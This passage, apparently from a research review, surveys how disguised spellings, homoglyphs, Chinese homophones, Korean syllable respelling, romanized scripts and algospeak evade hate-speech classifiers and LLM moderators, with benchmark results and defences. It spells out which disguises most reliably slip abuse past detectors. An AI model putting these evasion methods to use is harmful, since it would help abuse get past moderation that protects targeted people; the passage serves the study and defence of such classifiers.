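Wunderlin also repeated the "love" attack on Perspective's nine sample sentences. In 2018, the attack had lowered every score to 0.37 or less. In 2022, it lowered the average score from 0.81 to 0.53 in English and from 0.90 to 0.53 in German translation. Perspective had improved, but all nine edited English sentences and seven of the German ones would still have passed as non-toxic at a threshold of 0.7.

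Fine-tuned transformers still perform worse on heavily damaged text. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) tested RoBERTa on 3,000 tweets. Deleting 15% of the characters lowered its F1 from 0.97 to 0.76, and inserting characters at the same rate lowered it to 0.81. A version that combined RoBERTa with a graph network scored somewhat higher, at 0.80 and 0.86. But these models sort tweets into five categories, so some of the errors may be hateful tweets placed in the wrong hate category rather than classified as harmless.

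### A Polish classifier in 2026

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested a new safety classifier of the same name on the Polish part of Multilingual HateCheck, which they call HateCheck-PL. The classifier is a fine-tuned Polish version of BERT with separate outputs for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. On the 3,815 test sentences, its hate output caught 54% of the hateful ones and correctly passed 67% of the others.

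The breakdown by test shows where it failed:

| Test | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | 0.30 |
| Implicit or emotional hate | 0.37 |
| Hate with added spaces | 0.41 |
| Condemnation of hate | 0.48–0.61 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 0.51 |
| Positive mention of a group | 0.57 |
| Harmless profanity | 0.93 |

The 0.41 for added spaces is well below the 0.58 that XLM-T scored on this test in 2022 and GPT-3.5's 0.91 in 2023. But the spaces may explain only a small part of the failure, because Baszta caught 54% of hateful sentences overall and did worse on slurs with normal spelling.

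Górski and colleagues also list homoglyphs and leetspeak among the weaknesses that HateCheck-PL revealed, but the suite has no homoglyph test, and their breakdown gives no score for leetspeak. The evidence for both comes from a separate experiment on *Gadzi Język*, a set of 520 harmful requests to AI systems, mostly about crime. The team disguised these requests and counted how many of Baszta's five decisions per request changed.

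| Edit | Decisions changed | Average F1 over the five categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 |
| Homoglyphs | 5.5% | 0.48 |
| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 0.42 |
| Added spaces | 10.0% | 0.41 |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 0.30 |

Leetspeak was a more serious problem than homoglyphs, which were a minor one. Baszta's training data had included both, but apparently not added spaces or repeated letters, which may be why these changed more decisions. Restoring the normal spelling before classification reversed most of the effect. These results provide little evidence about insults, because nearly all the requests concern crime and only four count as vulgar.

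Górski and colleagues also compared Baszta with other moderation models on HateCheck-PL, this time counting a flag in any category. HerBERT-PL-Guard, a Polish model of the same size, had the highest F1, 0.79, but it flagged 59% of the non-hateful sentences. Baszta scored 0.71 and flagged 58% of them. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a small generative model, scored 0.64 and flagged 38%. A single F1 for the whole suite favors models that flag too much, because about 70% of the sentences are hateful. A program that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of about 0.82, higher than all three models.

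### What a fixed suite leaves out

HateCheck's sentences are short and clear, and each tests one thing. Real comments can combine a misspelled insult with sarcasm, a quotation and unrelated sentences. None of HateCheck's tests adds friendly words to an insult, although this was one of the most effective edits in 2018. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Moderation* that the suite doesn't cover dialects either. They sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that all five missed too much implicit hate, for which HateCheck has only one test. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness.

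A fixed suite also does not adapt its edits to the model, as an attacker can. The better of the two BERT models caught 70% of the sentences with swapped letters and 44% of those with added spaces. Its average of 57% over the five spelling tests is roughly what it would catch if an attacker chose among the edits at random. An attacker who had seen the results would always add spaces, and one who could query the model would keep looking for edits that evaded it more often.

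Public test sentences can also end up in training data. Górski and colleagues compared their training data with several benchmarks and found that it contained 899 of the 900 texts in PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark. They attributed Baszta's F1 of 0.997 at detecting unsafe PL-Guard texts to memorisation and discarded the result. They found no HateCheck-PL sentences in the training data, but they looked only for exact copies and couldn't check the data behind other companies' models. Melis and colleagues could rule out exposure to their test datasets for Flan-T5, but not for Llama 3 or Mistral.

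HateCheck's sentences and labels were on GitHub before Das and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, so the model may have seen them in training. But memorised labels probably don't explain its near-perfect scores on sentences with altered spelling, because they would have helped just as much with sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, and GPT-3.5 got only 41% of those right.

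## Transliteration, mixed languages and switched scripts

A typo leaves most of a word in place, so a spell checker can look for the nearest correct spelling. Changing the script can replace every character, and the result may have no standard spelling or may be a correctly spelled word with a different meaning.

### What happens to the tokens

Hindi's usual script, Devanagari, has 33 consonants and 13 vowels, while the Latin alphabet has 21 and 5. *Ceasing hate with MoH* (2021) explains that people therefore spell the same Hindi word in several ways when they use Latin letters. The word बेवकूफ, "fool", can become "bevakoof", "bewakoof" or "bewkuf", and none of these is a mistake. A tokenizer built mostly from English might split "bevakoof" into "be", "vak" and "oof", and "bewkuf" into "bew", "k" and "uf". These share no tokens, so a classifier that has learned one spelling may not recognize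 the other.

In Chinese, a writer can replace a character with one that sounds like it. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, give the example of 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"), which people often write as 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken"). Chinese versions of BERT usually treat each character as one token, so the model still receives two known tokens after the change, but they now describe food.

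Writers can also split a character into its parts. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes a sentence that says a man looks like a monkey, with 猴 ("monkey") written as 犭侯. One token becomes two, and the second is an old word for a nobleman. GPT-4o-mini flagged the sentence but interpreted it as comparing the man to a dog, because the character for "dog" also starts with 犭.

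Korean combines letters into syllable blocks. A block has one of 19 initial consonants, one of 21 vowels and one of 27 final consonants or none, and each of the 11,172 possible combinations has its own code. The word 바보 (babo, "fool") has two blocks. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) respell it as 밥오 by moving the second "b" to the end of the first block. It sounds the same, but both blocks have new codes, so the two spellings share no tokens if the tokenizer works with whole blocks. Typing the letters separately, as ㅂㅏㅂㅗ, turns the two blocks into four characters.

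### Ordinary writing that looks like a disguise

Most people who transliterate, mix languages or switch scripts aren't trying to hide anything. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) reports that Roman Urdu, which is Urdu in Latin letters, is common on social media and that Pakistani users routinely mix in English words. *Hybrid approach for transliteration of Algerian arabizi* (2018) describes arabizi, a mixture of Latin letters, digits and punctuation that Arabic speakers use in chats and text messages. A classifier that can't process such text will miss insults, and it may flag harmless messages because it misreads parts of them or treats unfamiliar spelling as a warning sign.

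Tools designed for English can make transliterated words harder to recognize. In arabizi, the digit 3 stands for a consonant that the Latin alphabet lacks, so "3arabi" means "Arabic". A program that undoes leetspeak by changing every 3 to an e would turn the word into "earabi".

Chinese abbreviations are also ambiguous, because people often shorten a word to the first letters of its pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin. Yang and colleagues point out that "sr" can stand for *sha ren*, "kill someone", or *sheng ri*, "birthday". For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 250 harmless comments from the Chinese platform RedNote that used the same kinds of replacement as abusive comments, mostly as wordplay or by accident.

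### Homophones and emoji in Chinese

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, took 4,582 Chinese posts, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30% of the characters in every post, offensive or harmless, with homophones or emoji. They tested GPT-4o, three open language models and a BERT classifier. All except GPT-4o were fine-tuned on another Chinese dataset. The table gives F1 averaged over the two classes when the language models were given instructions in Chinese.

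| Model | Clean | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| BERT classifier | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, so homophones removed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's advantage over guessing. The language of the instructions also affected GPT-4o's score. With English instructions, it scored only 0.621 on the emoji version.

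Yang and colleagues found much larger effects when they disguised only the toxic words. They used GPT-4o-mini to find these words in 2,533 toxic sentences, applied eight disguises, and discarded results that native speakers found hard to read. The table gives the percentage of toxic sentences that four of their nine models caught under six of the disguises.

| Disguise | o3-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-turbo |
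|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 81 | 83 | 91 |
| Homophones | 49 | 49 | 39 | 68 |
| First letters of pinyin | 57 | 56 | 42 | 79 |
| Split characters | 67 | 74 | 56 | 83 |
| Emoji | 71 | 73 | 59 | 90 |
| Full pinyin | 81 | 89 | 74 | 94 |
| Traditional characters | 92 | 94 | 82 | 95 |

Homophones were the most effective disguise against all four models. Full pinyin was much less effective, probably because it spells out the sound of the toxic word instead of suggesting another word.

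GPT-4o detected more toxic sentences when the toxic words were in traditional characters, the usual script in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than when the whole sentence was in simplified characters. Yang and colleagues suggest that the change makes models more sensitive to harmful content. But they changed the script only in toxic sentences, so GPT-4o may have been responding to the mixture of scripts itself. If so, it would also flag harmless posts more often when they mix scripts.

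Both studies used programs to disguise the text, but Guo and colleagues tested models on 500 real RedNote comments, half of them offensive. The best model, o3-mini, caught 136 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 19 harmless ones. GPT-4o caught 109 and wrongly flagged 6. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o caught only 93. One comment means "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like the Chinese for "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o checked for homophones, found none, and classified the comment as an ordinary description.

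These comments have no undisguised versions, so the study can't show how many of the misses the disguise caused, but the differences between types of replacement suggest that it mattered. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.89 on comments that used Latin letters but only 0.57 on those that replaced one Chinese character with another.

### Disguise and indirect wording

The most recent Chinese experiment, *Harder to Defend*, separates the effects of disguise and indirect wording. It starts with a language model trained to write abusive replies. A second round of training rewards the model for implying an insult instead of stating it, as in "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain". Smaller models then disguise its replies with homophones, swapped characters, traditional characters or emoji.

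The table gives the percentage of toxic texts that each detector missed after each stage. It includes only texts that a separate judge had confirmed as toxic.

| Detector | Abusive replies | Indirect wording | Indirect and disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent moderation service | 84 | 90 | 92 |
| Baidu moderation service | 84 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 79 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 67 | 69 |
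| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 65 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 45 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34 | 42 | 42 |

In *Harder to Defend*, indirect wording raised the miss rate by an average of 9 percentage points, and disguise added only 1. Disguise may have made so little difference because an indirect insult can contain few toxic words to hide. Yang and colleagues disguised the toxic words in existing toxic posts, and homophones lowered detection by 23 to 44 points for the four models in the table. *Harder to Defend* therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would recognize an open insult whose words were disguised.

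The disguise also made the text sound less natural, a drawback for the attacker. Human raters' naturalness scores fell from 4.20 to 3.59 on a five-point scale.

### Korean syllables

Lee and colleagues based their disguises on real reviews from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps. One of their sample phrases is about what "only Koreans can recognise", which suggests that some reviewers didn't want other people to understand them. Disguised Korean is therefore not necessarily abusive.

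The KOTOX dataset starts with 2,294 pairs of sentences, each pairing a toxic sentence with a neutral one. A program made three disguised versions of each pair by combining two, three or four kinds of change. These included respelling words by sound, using look-alike characters or foreign scripts, rearranging syllables or spaces, and adding symbols.

After training on clean sentences, XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, had an F1 of 0.95 on clean sentences but only 0.54 on disguised ones, which is close to guessing. Training on disguised sentences raised its F1 on disguised sentences to 0.90. The model couldn't have achieved that by flagging every odd spelling, because half of the disguised sentences were neutral. However, the same program disguised both the training and test sentences, so the result doesn't show how XLM-R would handle a new disguise.

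Lee and colleagues also asked models to restore disguised neutral sentences, and scored each result from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the original in runs of characters. GPT-4.1 scored 53 with five examples in the prompt, while three native speakers averaged 82 on a sample of 500 test sentences. Training on KOTOX raised the score of Qwen2.5, a much smaller model, from 15 to 36. The same training raised its score from 11 to 22 on 144 real reviews, so some of the benefit carried over to disguises that people had invented.

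### Hindi, Urdu and Arabic in Latin letters

*HateCheckHIn*, the Hindi version of HateCheck, adds six tests of mixed writing. In some, the whole sentence is Hindi in Latin letters or English in Devanagari. Others change the script of only the slur, or combine Hindi and English words. The 2022 study ran the suite on Perspective and on two fine-tuned versions of multilingual BERT, labeled H-21 and C-21. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each flagged.

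| Classifier | Hateful, standard tests | Harmless, standard tests | Hateful, mixed writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 70 | 23 | 30 |
| Multilingual BERT, H-21 | 69 | 67 | 14 |
| Multilingual BERT, C-21 | 53 | 38 | 45 |

Perspective missed more than two thirds of the hateful sentences in mixed writing. The H-21 model flagged hateful and harmless Hindi at almost the same rate but flagged little of the mixed writing, so it seems to have responded more to a sentence's form than to its meaning. Like HateCheck's spelling tests, the mixed tests are limited because their sentences are all hateful and aren't copies of the standard ones.

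Kara-Isitt and colleagues measured the consistency, not accuracy, of five language models on Urdu posts. The models labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, translated it into English, and labeled the translation. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their labels for 16% to 18% of the posts, Llama-3.1-8B for 27% and Qwen2.5-7B for 32%. Depending on the model, 2% to 10% of the posts were labeled normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English. For GPT-4o this share was only 2.4%, so most of its changes were of other kinds, such as from "hateful" to "offensive" or from "offensive" to "normal".

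The models changed fewer labels on posts in Roman Urdu or a mixture of Urdu and English than on posts in Urdu script. Latin letters may have helped, but these posts came from different datasets and may have been easier to label. An unchanged label can also be wrong. Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the result suggestive. It doesn't isolate the effect of script, because translation also changes the language.

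The amount of evidence varies widely between languages. Kara-Isitt and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from a leading workshop on online abuse between 2017 and 2025. More than 100 dealt with English, six to eight with Hindi, four or five with Arabic, and none with Urdu or Bengali. For script disguises, Chinese has the best evidence, including tests on real comments. Korean has a large set of matched sentences, and Hindi has a suite of invented ones. Jigsaw has published its own results on mixed-language comments. For romanized Arabic, the available figures come mainly from other tasks, such as translation.

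### Remedies for particular scripts

Back-transliteration converts romanized text into its usual script before a classifier reads it. *Arabic natural language processing* (2019) reports its effect on the machine translation of arabizi. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, was at most 4.3 without conversion, 6.0 with automatic conversion and 10.7 with manual conversion. Automatic conversion achieved about a quarter of the gain from manual conversion. One reason is that a Latin letter can stand for several Arabic ones, and a vowel may not correspond to any letter. French words can also look like arabizi.

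It is uncertain whether abuse detection would improve as much. *Sexism detection* (2021), which introduces a collection of Algerian comments, warns that classifying arabizi without converting it could give wrong results, and proposes identifying the language first.

One remedy for Chinese homophones is to convert the text to pinyin, which makes words that sound the same look the same. Xiao and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B then scored 0.637 on both clean and disguised posts. The disguise no longer affected the score, but the model had done better on disguised posts in Chinese characters, scoring 0.666. Pinyin also removes the written difference between toxic words and harmless ones that sound like them.

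Giving the model both the characters and the pinyin worked better for GPT-4o. In Xiao and colleagues' results, its score rose from 0.727 to 0.741 on homophones and fell from 0.796 to 0.763 on clean posts, although they write that giving both lowered every model's performance. On the RedNote comments, Guo and colleagues found that with added pinyin GPT-4o caught 125 offensive comments instead of 109, but it also raised three more false alarms.

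Ma and colleagues use sound to find possible disguises and context to check them:

1. They link characters that sound alike, ignoring tone and allowing for regional confusions such as "n" and "l".
2. They compare each run of characters in a comment with a list of toxic words and mark any run that could sound like one.
3. A language model calculates the probability of the comment as written, P(X), and with the toxic word restored, P(X′). If log P(X′) − log P(X) is positive, the restored version is more likely. The program makes the replacement with the largest difference and repeats the calculation.

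The check is essential because, by sound alone, 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") matches 杠精 (gàngjīng, "troll"). On homophone-disguised posts from ToxiCloakCN, only 11% of the characters marked in step 2 were actually disguised. Step 3 raised this to 91%, but the share of disguised characters found fell from 93% to 69%. The full method had an F1 of 0.75 for finding exactly the right characters in a post, compared with 0.48 for the next-best method, a general spelling corrector. The full method can restore only words on its list, and it doesn't handle split characters or emoji.

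Training on disguised text can produce larger gains, but a small set of examples can make a model flag unusual writing in general. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on ten examples. It then caught 98% of toxic sentences with split characters, up from 59%, but it also flagged 31% of harmless sentences, up from 3%. Native speakers found that it still misread about three quarters of the split characters they checked. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead raised detection to 87% and false alarms only to 4%, although the model misread split characters about as often.

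Lee and colleagues' training data contained a disguised neutral sentence for every disguised toxic one. XLM-R trained on this data also did slightly better on clean sentences, with an F1 of 0.96 instead of 0.95.

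## How people disguise abuse in real comments

Researchers or their programs produced most of the disguised texts in the previous sections. A classifier that resists these invented edits is of limited use if people disguise their insults in other ways. Several teams have therefore searched large collections of posts for altered spellings, and others have asked people why they use them.

### Searching by sound

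Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, extracted over 600,000 altered spellings from about 18 million texts. They chose sources likely to contain abuse, including tweets, Wikipedia and Reddit comments, and search queries. News comments made up about two thirds of the collection.

The ANTHRO method relies on people usually changing how a word looks without changing how it sounds, as in "republikan". It builds on Soundex, an old system for matching surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Soundex can't handle "mor0n", because it doesn't treat a zero as an "o", and it gives many unrelated words the same code. ANTHRO treats look-alike characters as the letters they resemble and can keep more than one letter at the start.

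The second test is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. For their attacks, Le and colleagues kept the first two letters and allowed a distance of 1.

To look up "moron", the program keeps "mo", drops the second "o", turns "r" into 6 and "n" into 5, and adds a zero to fill the last place, which gives the code MO650. The table shows what would happen to six other words if they occurred in the collection.

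| Word | Code | Distance from "moron" | Accepted as a variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| mor0n | MO650 | 1 | Yes |
| mooron | MO650 | 1 | Yes |
| morn | MO650 | 1 | Yes |
| morooon | MO650 | 2 | No |
| mourn | MO650 | 2 | No |
| maron | MA650 | 1 | No |

Raising the limit to 2 would add "morooon", a likely disguise, but also "mourn". "Morn" passes at either limit, though anyone writing it probably means the morning. Ye and colleagues describe the same problem with "maim" and "mam", which the method treats as variants of each other.

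### Do people write what the attacks produce?

Le and colleagues used ANTHRO and three earlier attacks to generate as many spellings of offensive words as they could, then checked which ones people had used. For news sites, they searched 34 million comments for spellings of about 3,000 words. For Reddit, they checked only five swear words and counted a spelling if at least 50 different people had used it.

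| Attack | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |

VIPER's accented letters hardly ever appeared in real comments. Neither did DeepWordBug's spellings, which in these tests used look-alike letters instead of the typos described earlier. People more often repeated letters ("diiirty"), added hyphens, or capitalized part of a word to bring out a second meaning, as in "democRATs".

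The comparison favors ANTHRO because it can suggest only spellings that someone has already written, so it would score 100% if checked against its own sources. The 34 million news comments were apparently separate from those sources, but they were the same kind of text. Even so, 44% of the spellings ANTHRO had collected never appeared in them, so real spellings must vary widely.

The percentages also make TextBugger look less realistic than it is. It produced about two thirds as many spellings found in real news comments as ANTHRO did, but mixed them with about 141,000 that didn't occur there. A match doesn't prove that the writer was disguising a word, since TextBugger can turn "dumb" into "dub", which people write for other reasons.

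### Attacking classifiers with real spellings

ANTHRO's attack uses the search loop described earlier but takes its replacements from the collected spellings. Le and colleagues ran it on a version of BERT that ignores capitals and on RoBERTa, which doesn't. They used three datasets, covering toxic comments, hateful tweets and personal attacks, and drew 200 texts from each three times.

The attacks were repeated after normalization with three programs, which removed accents, replaced look-alike characters and corrected spelling. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the datasets. The last row shows a combined attack that can use spellings from either ANTHRO or TextBugger.

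| Attack | BERT | BERT, normalized text | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, normalized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 7% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| Combined | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

The paper's abstract lists attack success rates for ANTHRO of about 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa, but those are the combined attack's rates on normalized text. ANTHRO alone fooled BERT less often than TextBugger did. VIPER nearly always fooled RoBERTa but rarely fooled BERT, because BERT's default setting removes accents.

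Le and colleagues argue that human spellings are harder to correct because they follow no fixed rules. The results for RoBERTa support this, since normalization barely reduced ANTHRO's success. Against BERT, however, adding the spelling corrector to the other two programs lowered the success of both ANTHRO and TextBugger by 12 percentage points. Much of ANTHRO's advantage on RoBERTa may therefore come from its unusual capitals, which never reach BERT.

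Le and colleagues also tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. Its reported precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they replaced a random quarter of the words with human-written spellings, to 0.82 when they replaced half, and to 0.12 under the combined attack. Because every comment was toxic, any flag would have been correct and precision would always have been 1, so these figures must be the share of comments that Perspective caught.

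The gap between 0.82 and 0.12 shows the effect of searching, and the result for ordinary users would probably lie between the two. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, make a similar point about earlier experiments, which probably overstate the threat when they alter every word and understate it when they alter single words without targeting them.

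### Two defences

The first defence was a convolutional network that reads each word's sound code instead of its spelling. It cut ANTHRO's success rate to between 2% and 15%, depending on the dataset. The low rate is unsurprising because ANTHRO may use only spellings that share a code with the original word, so most of its edits do not change the network's input. TextBugger's edits often change the code, and the combined attack succeeded 86% of the time on the toxic comments and 92% on the personal attacks. A network that used the two-letter codes above would also read "moron" and "mourn" as the same word.

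The second defence was adversarial training. Le and colleagues collected a separate set of spellings from news comments, as a defender without the attacker's list would have to, and trained BERT on altered copies of its training texts. ANTHRO then succeeded 30% to 41% of the time. The combined attack still succeeded 72% of the time on the toxic comments and 67% on the personal attacks, but this defence worked better than the first against edits it wasn't designed for.

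### NoisyHate and CrypText

Ye and colleagues turned ANTHRO's spellings into a fixed test set, NoisyHate. They started with about two million public comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels, and removed duplicates, links, numbers, emoji and any sentence with a nonstandard English word, leaving about 132,000 comments. A BERT model then found the word in each sentence that most affected the sentence's toxicity score, and a program replaced that word with a spelling of it from social media.

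Repeated letters dominate ANTHRO's collection, so the team raised the odds of selecting rarer kinds of alteration. They kept 1,339 of the resulting 2,120 sentences after paid workers checked them.

NoisyHate therefore puts real people's disguised spellings into comments that other people wrote about other things, so the resulting sentences are artificial. The cleaning step had removed comments whose writers used nonstandard words themselves. The mix of alterations also doesn't reflect how common each kind is.

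Perspective had the lowest detection rate on clean text, at 81%, and the highest on perturbed text, at 67%. At the same threshold of 0.5, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets caught 92% of the clean sentences but fewer of the perturbed ones than BERT, which caught 56%. BERT may have been at a disadvantage because a BERT model had chosen which words to alter.

Changing one word made Perspective miss about a sixth of the comments it would otherwise have caught. That fraction is probably closer than the results of a search attack to what a person could achieve with a familiar misspelling.

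*CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) put the same lookup method online. Its database, CrypText, held more than two million different words and spellings under about 400,000 sound codes, and a program kept adding new ones from Twitter. Users can look up a word's variants, insert them into a text, convert them back to standard spelling or follow their use on Reddit. By default, a lookup allows a distance of 3, which finds more disguises than ANTHRO's limit of 1 but also more unrelated words.

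The team used CrypText to show that a search for standard spellings misses much of the hostility about a subject. Of the November 2021 tweets they found by searching for "democrats", 67% were negative. The share rose to 87% when they added altered spellings to the search. For "vaccine", it rose from 46% to 61%.

The direction is plausible, but the size of the first increase is doubtful. Even if every tweet with an altered spelling was negative, they would have to make up about 60% of the results to raise the negative share from 67% to 87%. That seems too many for such a common word, so the sample may have contained a far higher proportion of altered spellings than Twitter as a whole.

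### Look-alike letters on Twitter

Look-alike characters were rare in the news comments, but they are easy to find on Twitter. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023) took 41 offensive words, including "moron" and "loser", and replaced one letter at a time with a Cyrillic homoglyph. In December 2022, a search for the resulting 247 spellings found 90,788 tweets from about 32,000 accounts, dating back to 2009.

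For *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) searched for tweets containing non-Latin characters. One such character was enough for a tweet to be included, but the tweets contained an average of 17, not counting emoji. Most were Cyrillic look-alikes, although the writers used 1,281 different characters in all. A sample of 1,000 tweets contained 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words, and 172 of those spellings consisted entirely of look-alikes. Look-alikes new to the collection appeared every year from 2009 to 2022, so a defence that depends on a fixed list of characters will miss some.

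For the 2023 study, two annotators read 700 of the tweets. They judged nearly all of them offensive but only 40% hateful, and most of the hate was aimed at women. The team then ran seven transformer classifiers on three versions of the sample.

| Version of the tweets | F1, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| As posted | 0.04–0.52 |
| Cyrillic look-alikes replaced | 0.52–0.67 |
| All look-alikes replaced | 0.59–0.71 |

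Each version contains the same tweets, so the differences between rows come from the characters. This makes the comparison stronger evidence about real disguises than NoisyHate, whose sentences are partly artificial. Not all the classifiers performed well once the text was readable. One model's recall rose from 0.46 to 0.98, but its precision stayed at 0.46 because it was flagging almost everything.

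Training the classifiers on part of the sample, with the look-alikes left in, raised the best F1 to 0.88. The training tweets came from the same search terms, so the classifiers might do worse on look-alikes from another source.

The look-alike characters also caused Twitter's software to mislabel the language of tweets. The annotators found that 92% of the tweets were in English, but Twitter labeled 21% as English and 61% as Czech, a language that doesn't use Cyrillic. A platform that chooses its classifier by language could send an English insult to the wrong classifier.

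### Code words and algospeak

Some disguises replace the whole word. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017) describes Twitter users who used ordinary words as code for the groups they were attacking. Most people use these words in their usual sense, so a filter can't simply block them. The classifier has to use the rest of the tweet to determine which meaning is intended.

"Algospeak", from "algorithm" and "speak", is a newer name for vocabulary that people use to avoid automated moderation. It is best known from TikTok, where users write "yt" for "white" and "unalive" for "kill". *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, notes that people often avoid words they only assume are forbidden.

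Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe the choice that a writer faces. A stronger disguise is less likely to be caught but also harder to understand. They model the share of readers who understand a text as

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

where d is the amount of alteration, β is the amount at which half the readers lose the meaning, and α sets how sharply understanding falls around that point. If D(d) is the probability that a classifier flags the text, the writer does best at the d with the highest value of U × (1 − D).

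Suppose 95% of readers understand a misspelled insult and a classifier flags it 85% of the time. Multiplying the share of readers who understand it by the rate at which the classifier misses it gives 0.95 × 0.15, or about 0.14. For a code word that 40% of readers understand and the classifier flags 30% of the time, the product is 0.28. In a group where 90% know the code word, the product is 0.63. Code words therefore work best among people who already know them, which means a larger β in the formula.

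Researchers wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered one to five words in each, using seven kinds of disguise. They asked seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, whether each statement contained misinformation.

Respelling words, for example with digits for letters, had little effect. Six of the seven models still caught more than half of the statements when five words were respelled. Code words worked much better, and replacing two to four words was usually enough to get half of the statements past a model. But code words also hid the meaning. GPT-4o-mini recovered the original word behind a single code word only 40% of the time.

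These results agree with GPT-3.5's high scores on HateCheck's misspelled sentences. They suggest that the spellings in ANTHRO's collection are a smaller problem for large language models than they were for BERT, but they aren't direct evidence about insults. A researcher invented the disguises, and the study, like HateCheck's spelling tests, included no harmless texts for comparison. The team also used language models in place of human readers, who might know a code word that GPT-4o-mini couldn't guess.

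### Why people alter words

Evading a classifier is only one reason people alter their text. The extra letters in "stuuupid" imitate a drawn-out voice and strengthen the insult. "DemocRATs" and "repubLIEcans" are political jokes that work only if the reader notices the change. People also use look-alike characters for their appearance. *Data interference* (2025) reports that these characters are widespread on social media and links them to the use of typefaces in building brands and online identities. All of these changes can lower a toxicity score, whatever the writer intended.

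Others disguise words because they expect a platform to remove harmless posts. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (Calhoun and Fawcett, 2023) found that TikTok users most often altered words about race, gender and sexuality. The habit then spread to posts at little risk of removal, where people altered words to be creative, comment on society or signal their politics. TikTok creators interviewed for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) said that disguising words helped them avoid penalties but often got in the way of making good videos.

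A survey summarized in *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (2025) suggests that people mainly altered words in posts on subjects they believed TikTok moderated, although some groups, particularly Black users, also did so to play with language. The post argues against disguising words for sexual violence, partly because it makes such posts harder to find for people who want support and harder to filter out for people who want to avoid them.

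Ungless, Markl and Ross surveyed 627 British users for *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024). Those from marginalized groups often felt that TikTok had removed or hidden posts that broke no rules. The survey measures what people believe, and users can't always tell whether TikTok has hidden a video or few people wanted to watch it.

The fear has some basis in other research. Ungless and colleagues describe a 2021 survey of several platforms in which Black and transgender users reported losing posts that followed the rules. Conservative users also lost many posts, but theirs had more often broken rules on hate speech or misinformation.

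Le, Ye and colleagues suggest treating an altered spelling as a warning sign, particularly in a text about a controversial subject. That could catch more abuse, since they often found hyphenated names of religions and nationalities in racist posts. But it would also penalize people who disguise words because they have had harmless posts removed, and those people often write about the same controversial subjects.

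### How often disguises succeed

Researchers can't tell from collections of posts how often disguised abuse gets past moderation, because they mostly find the posts that a platform has left online. Suppose people post 1,000 disguised insults and the platform removes 900. A later search could find at most 100. If the platform removed only 100, the search could find up to 900. In both cases, every insult found would look like a success. The deleted tweets that Rusert and colleagues used don't solve the problem, since outsiders can't tell whether the platform or the writer deleted them.

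The collections also don't show what share of abuse is disguised. ANTHRO finds only spellings that sound like the original, and Cooper and colleagues searched only for 41 words with a Cyrillic letter in them, so neither method would find a new code word.

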